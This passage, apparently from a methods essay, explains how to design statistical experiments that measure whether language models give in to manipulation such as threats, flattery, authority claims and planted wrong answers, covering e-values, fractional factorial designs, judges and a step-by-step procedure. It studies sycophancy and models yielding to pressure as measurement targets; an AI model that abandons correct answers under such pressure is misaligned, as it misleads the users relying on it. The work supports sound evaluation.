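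For example, the hypothesis might be that a threat does no net harm, so an answer that changes is equally likely to become wrong or right. For each item whose answer changes, the evaluator multiplies the money by 1.5 if the answer became wrong and by 0.5 if it became right. The two multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. After 11 answers have become wrong and two have become right, the money is 1.5¹¹ × 0.5² = 21.6 and the evaluator can stop.

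This freedom reduces statistical power somewhat. If the evaluator had planned to examine exactly 13 changed answers, an ordinary one-sided test would have given a p-value of 1.1%. The e-value gives only a bound of 1/21.6, or 4.6%.

*Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (Yu, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) combines e-values with balanced designs. It tests the hypothesis that the factors have an effect large enough to matter, so rejecting that hypothesis means that the effect is negligible. In a manipulation test, this would let the evaluator stop once a model has clearly resisted the pressure.

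The team tried the method on a DeepSeek model, asking it to write a standard proof in statistics. The two factors of interest were whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt included formulas. The other two factors were the length of the prompt and the precision of the role description. The team collected eight answers for each of the 16 combinations, or 128 in all. Each answer earned up to six points for the steps of the proof, minus a penalty for length.

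Yu and colleagues then compared four procedures on this pool of answers. Their own procedure stopped after four of the eight batches, with an e-value of about 23. The other three, one that used random combinations and two that adapted the design to earlier results, used all eight batches without reaching a conclusion. A conventional test on all 128 answers supported the early stop (p = 0.014).

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 128 answers include the ones that led to the early stop. Each batch also had room for all 16 combinations, so the method may have reduced the number of repeats without leaving out any conditions. All the answers are to one exercise, so the result may not hold for other proofs.

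The conclusion that the two factors hardly matter also depends on a doubtful threshold. Yu and colleagues treat a coefficient of 0.5 as roughly half a point. But they code the factors as −1 and +1, so a coefficient of 0.5 means a full-point difference between the two settings. The coefficient for formulas was 0.283, so including them raised the score by about 0.57 points, more than the half point they say would matter.

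The paper's simulations provide better evidence for the method. When the true effects were negligible, the balanced design stopped after 1.4 batches on average, compared with 7.7 for random combinations. Its false alarm rate was 5.8%, close to the intended 5%. One adaptive procedure had a rate of 19.6% because its bets were not fair under every version of the hypothesis. The simulated data followed a normal distribution, so right-or-wrong answers would need a different e-value. The paper's guarantee of precise effect estimates applies only to experiments that run to their planned end.

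### Advice to practitioners

Statisticians in other fields have long recommended designed experiments, and some testers of AI systems now do the same. O'Brien (2025) wrote *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* for people who test software for the US military. O'Brien argues that language model testing in universities and companies falls short of the standards for scientific test design that the US defence department set in 2009.

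The paper lists factors that an evaluator could vary, including typos, jargon and factual errors in the prompt, and contradictory or outdated documents in the system's library. It recommends pairs of items that differ in one respect, such as the same question with and without a typo. To test for sycophancy, it suggests prompts in which the user states something false or the correct answer is "no", and follow-ups such as "Are you sure?"

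O'Brien warns that even a simple system has too many factors to test them all, and advises evaluators to set priorities based on how people will use the system, what decision-makers need to know and what the budget allows. Dropping factors is the simplest way to do this, but a fractional factorial design may let an evaluator keep more of them. For example, seven on/off factors make 128 combinations, but a resolution IV design can test all seven factors using only 16 of those combinations, without aliasing any main effect with a two-factor interaction.

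Some of the factors that matter may be settings of the evaluation itself, such as the prompt format and the maximum length of an answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes factorial experiments on these settings and reports that they can move one model's score from near zero to about 90%. They could also distort a manipulation test even when they stay fixed. For example, if a threat makes a model write longer answers, a tight length limit will cut off more of them, and the evaluator may record the missing answers as harm from the threat.

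## A worked comparison: three ways to spend 16,000 model calls

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 items, a budget of 16,000 calls and five on/off factors: an appeasing system prompt, flattery, a claim of authority, a planted wrong answer and a threat. A program scores the answers as right or wrong. These numbers and all the other inputs below are invented, so an evaluator should replace them with figures from a pilot. Here are three ways to spend the budget:

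- *Complete grid*: 500 items, each under all 32 conditions.
- *Half fractions*: 1,000 items, each under 16 conditions. Half of the items get one half fraction and the rest get the other.
- *Quarter fractions*: 2,000 items, each under eight conditions. Each of the four complementary quarter fractions goes to 500 items.

All three plans collect 500 answers under every condition. They differ only in how many items those answers come from.

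### The error of a main effect

Take the threat as an example. If an item runs once under each of m conditions, the threat is on in m/2 of them and off in the other m/2. In the earlier formula for paired differences, m/2 then takes the place of the number of repeats. If the noise is the same with and without the threat, the variance of the average effect over N items is

(var(effect) + 4·var(noise)/m) / N

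The total number of calls is B = N·m, so the same variance can be written as

var(effect)·m/B + 4·var(noise)/B

Only the first term depends on the plan, and it doubles when the number of conditions per item doubles. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) uses the same formula for medical and educational trials run at many sites. The sites correspond to items, and the participants to calls.

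Suppose var(effect) is 0.09, a standard deviation of 30 points, as it would be if the threat lowered accuracy by 60 points on half the items and did nothing on the rest. Suppose also that var(noise) is 0.15, about the variance for an item the model gets right 82% of the time. The table gives variances in squared percentage points. The last column is the smallest average effect the evaluator would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

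| Plan | Variance from items | Variance from noise | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete grid, 500 × 32 | 1.80 | 0.38 | 1.47 points | 4.1 points |
| Half fractions, 1,000 × 16 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.13 points | 3.2 points |
| Quarter fractions, 2,000 × 8 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.91 points | 2.5 points |

To match the quarter fractions, the complete grid would need about 42,000 calls.

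The calculation applies to one factor at a time. The five factors couldn't all have effects as uneven as this threat's, because the variance of a right-or-wrong answer can't exceed 0.25. Noise accounts for 0.15, and each factor with an effect variance of 0.09 adds a quarter of 0.09, so five such factors would bring the total to 0.26.

If the evaluator cares only about these 2,000 items, the quarter fractions have an even larger advantage. They cover every item, so noise is the only remaining source of error, and the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. The complete grid leaves out 1,500 items, and its standard error falls only to 1.3 points.

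### Why conditions can serve as repeats

None of the plans repeats a prompt, yet noise adds no more to the error than if the evaluator had used all 16,000 calls to measure the threat alone. This is because every answer contributes to the estimate for every factor, as in Yates's weighings. Under the quarter fractions, each item has four answers with the threat and four without it. These work like four repeats of each condition, except that the other factors vary across them in a balanced way.

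Eight is the smallest number of conditions per item that can separate five main effects within each item. With four, the same 2,000 items would need only 8,000 calls, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The actual error would be larger, because there would be more aliasing within each item and the other factors' effects also vary between items.

The quarter fractions have a milder version of this problem. Within each item, the effect of the threat can't be separated from an interaction, such as the one between the system prompt and the claim of authority. The interaction's average cancels across the four groups of items, but its variation between items does not. If that variation has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for the threat rises from 0.91 to 0.97 points.

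### Adding wordings

So far, the calculation treats one threatening sentence as if it represented all threats. Suppose the average effects of different threats vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. With V wordings, this adds 0.05²/V to the variance, whatever the plan. The standard errors, in percentage points, become:

| Plan | 1 wording | 4 wordings | 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete grid | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
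| Half fractions | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Quarter fractions | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With one wording, the choice among the three plans makes almost no difference. A complete grid with four wordings is much more precise than quarter fractions with one. An evaluator with time for only one improvement should therefore write more threats rather than work out a fractional design.

If each item gets only one wording, adding wordings doesn't add calls, and each of 16 wordings runs on 125 of the 2,000 items. Every factor needs its own set of wordings, and the evaluator assigns wordings from each set independently of the other sets.

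A standard deviation of 5 points is not a pessimistic assumption. Islam and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.45 in log-odds across paraphrases, which is about 11 percentage points when the model gives in half the time and about 4 when it gives in 10% of the time.

### When another plan is better

If the threat affects all items almost equally, the number of items hardly matters. If the standard deviation between items is 5 points instead of 30, and there is one fixed wording, the three designs have standard errors of 0.65, 0.63 and 0.62 points. The complete grid is then the best choice, because it is simpler to analyse and shows every combination on the same items.

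The complete grid is also the sensible choice if only 500 items exist and the evaluator can afford all 16,000 calls. Running eight conditions four times each on every item would estimate main effects with the same precision but leave more effects aliased within each item. If money is tight, running quarter fractions on the 500 items takes only 4,000 calls and raises the standard error from 1.47 to 1.82 points.

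The comparison assumed that the items already existed. If preparing a new item costs as much as r calls, the earlier rule for the number of repeats gives the best number of conditions per item as

m = 2 × √[ r × var(noise)/var(effect) ]

Raudenbush and Liu derive this rule for sites and participants. With the variances above, quarter fractions are the cheapest of the three plans when a new item costs less than about 19 calls. Half fractions are cheapest between 19 and 77 calls, and the complete grid is cheapest above that. *The Paradox of Robustness* paid $0.0003 per call, and at that price the complete grid is cheapest when an item costs more than about two cents to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues paid $1.84 per agent run, and at that price quarter fractions are cheapest when an item costs less than about $35.

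#### Interactions

An evaluator who mainly wants to measure interactions should probably use half fractions. In the quarter fractions, for example, the interaction between the system prompt and the claim of authority shares a column with the threat. If this interaction is the same for every item, its standard error is 1.2 points under the complete grid and the half fractions, but 1.8 under the quarter fractions because the threat's effect varies between items. If the interaction itself also varies between items, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard errors are 1.8 for the complete grid, 1.5 for the half fractions and 1.9 for the quarter fractions. The half fractions then do best because they use twice as many items as the complete grid and still keep the interaction separate from all the main effects.

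#### The effect of one manipulation alone

*Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) advises researchers to decide whether they want main effects or *simple effects* before choosing a design. A simple effect is the effect of one factor when the others are fixed at specific settings, such as the effect of a threat in an otherwise neutral prompt.

All three plans are poor at measuring this directly, because only two of the 32 conditions are relevant. In the complete grid, the direct comparison has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The evaluator can reduce this to 1.2 points, still with 16,000 calls, by not combining factors and instead running each of the 2,000 items three times with a neutral prompt and once with each factor alone.

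In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) used a similar layout to test how social cues affect sycophancy. They ran each item with a neutral prompt and seven variants, including one that asked for reassurance and one that expressed distress. This layout suits their question of how each cue alone changes a model's behaviour.

#### The worst condition

Each condition gets 500 answers under every plan, so if accuracy is about 70%, each condition's score has a standard error of about 2 points. That is too imprecise to choose reliably among 32 conditions with similar scores. A two-stage search works better. The evaluator first runs quarter fractions on 1,000 items and uses the fitted effects to predict the eight most harmful conditions, then uses the other 8,000 calls to run those eight on the 1,000 unused items. This lowers the standard error of each score to about 1.4 points. The new answers also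 remove the exaggeration of harm caused by the first selection, though choosing the lowest of the eight new scores brings some of it back.

#### Judges

If a judge model has to read every answer and each reading uses as much of the budget as a model call, the budget covers 8,000 scored answers instead of 16,000. This halves the number of scored answers under every plan, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the evaluator also has to decide how many judges to use.

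Suppose judges differ in how much more harshly they score threatened answers than neutral ones, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With quarter fractions on 1,000 items and one judge, the standard error is 3.3 points, not counting the error from wordings. Having three judges read every answer leaves enough calls for only 500 items but lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. Dividing the 1,000 items among the three judges lowers it to 2.2 points and uses no more calls than one judge. The same judge should score all eight answers to an item, so that a judge who is strict in every condition doesn't distort the difference.

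The best judge may vary by item, because a small specialised judge can be more reliable in its domain than an expensive general one. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) proposes an adaptive method for this case, assuming that each judge's cost is known but its noise on each item is not.

Human labels can correct the judges, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for how many to buy. The best ratio of labels to judge scores is the square root of the product of two ratios: the cost of a score divided by the cost of a label, and the variance from correcting the judge divided by the variance from sampling prompts. If a label costs 100 times as much as a score and the variances are equal, the evaluator should label one answer in ten. In the paper's own experiment, the best share under this rule was about 17% of the answers, but only 5% had labels.

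### A procedure

The steps below use 800 calls for a pilot and 800 for a final check, leaving 14,400 for quarter fractions on 1,800 items. With one fixed wording, this raises the standard error only from 0.91 to 0.96 points.

1. **Run a pilot.** Put 50 items through eight conditions, asking every prompt twice. Read some of the prompts and answers, since a faulty wording can ruin the results. Messing excluded one version of a prompt for MMLU because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%.

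2. **Estimate the variance components.** Half the rate at which paired answers disagree estimates the noise. Next, calculate each item's average with the threat on minus its average with the threat off. If these differences have a variance of 0.1275 and the noise is 0.15, subtracting 4 × 0.15/16 leaves 0.09 for the effect. With 50 items, this estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The pilot is too small to measure how much wordings differ. If it divided the 50 items among four wordings, the average for each would have a standard error of about 10 points.

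3. **Name the interactions to protect.** Do this before seeing the main results. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on feedback to hospital staff that ran 32 of 64 combinations. Its primary analysis included every main effect, every two-way interaction and half of the three-way interactions, chosen in advance. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using 16 of 32 combinations only to screen main effects and leaving interactions to a follow-up with fewer factors.

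4. **Choose the fractions and wordings.** Use quarter fractions if main effects matter most, and half fractions if several interactions do. Write about 16 wordings of each manipulation, preferably with several writers, and check that none of them changes the task or the answer format.

5. **Randomise.** Within each topic, assign items to the four quarter fractions at random. Then assign the wordings of each factor at random, spreading them evenly over the fractions. Shuffle the order of the calls as well, in case the model changes partway through.

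6. **Fit a model with item effects.** Each item needs its own baseline, and the manipulations' effects should be allowed to vary between items and between wordings. A simpler analysis for one factor is to calculate the average effect for each of its 16 wordings and treat these averages as the data. In the example, they would have a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so the standard error of the overall effect is 6.3/√16, or about 1.6 points.

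7. **Report intervals.** With 16 wordings, a 95% interval extends 2.13 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about 3.4 points here. Correct for multiple tests, and list which effects share a column and how many wordings and writers the result rests on.

8. **Check the predictions.** If the design left some conditions untested, predict the accuracy for a few of them and then run them. Two conditions with 400 answers each would have standard errors of about 2.3 points. The quarter fractions leave no condition untested, so the evaluator can instead spend all 800 calls on the condition with the lowest predicted accuracy, using items that have not yet run under it. This gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the result differs from the prediction by more than about 5 points, the model has probably left out an important interaction, and the evaluator should run every combination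 of the factors involved before relying on its other predictions.
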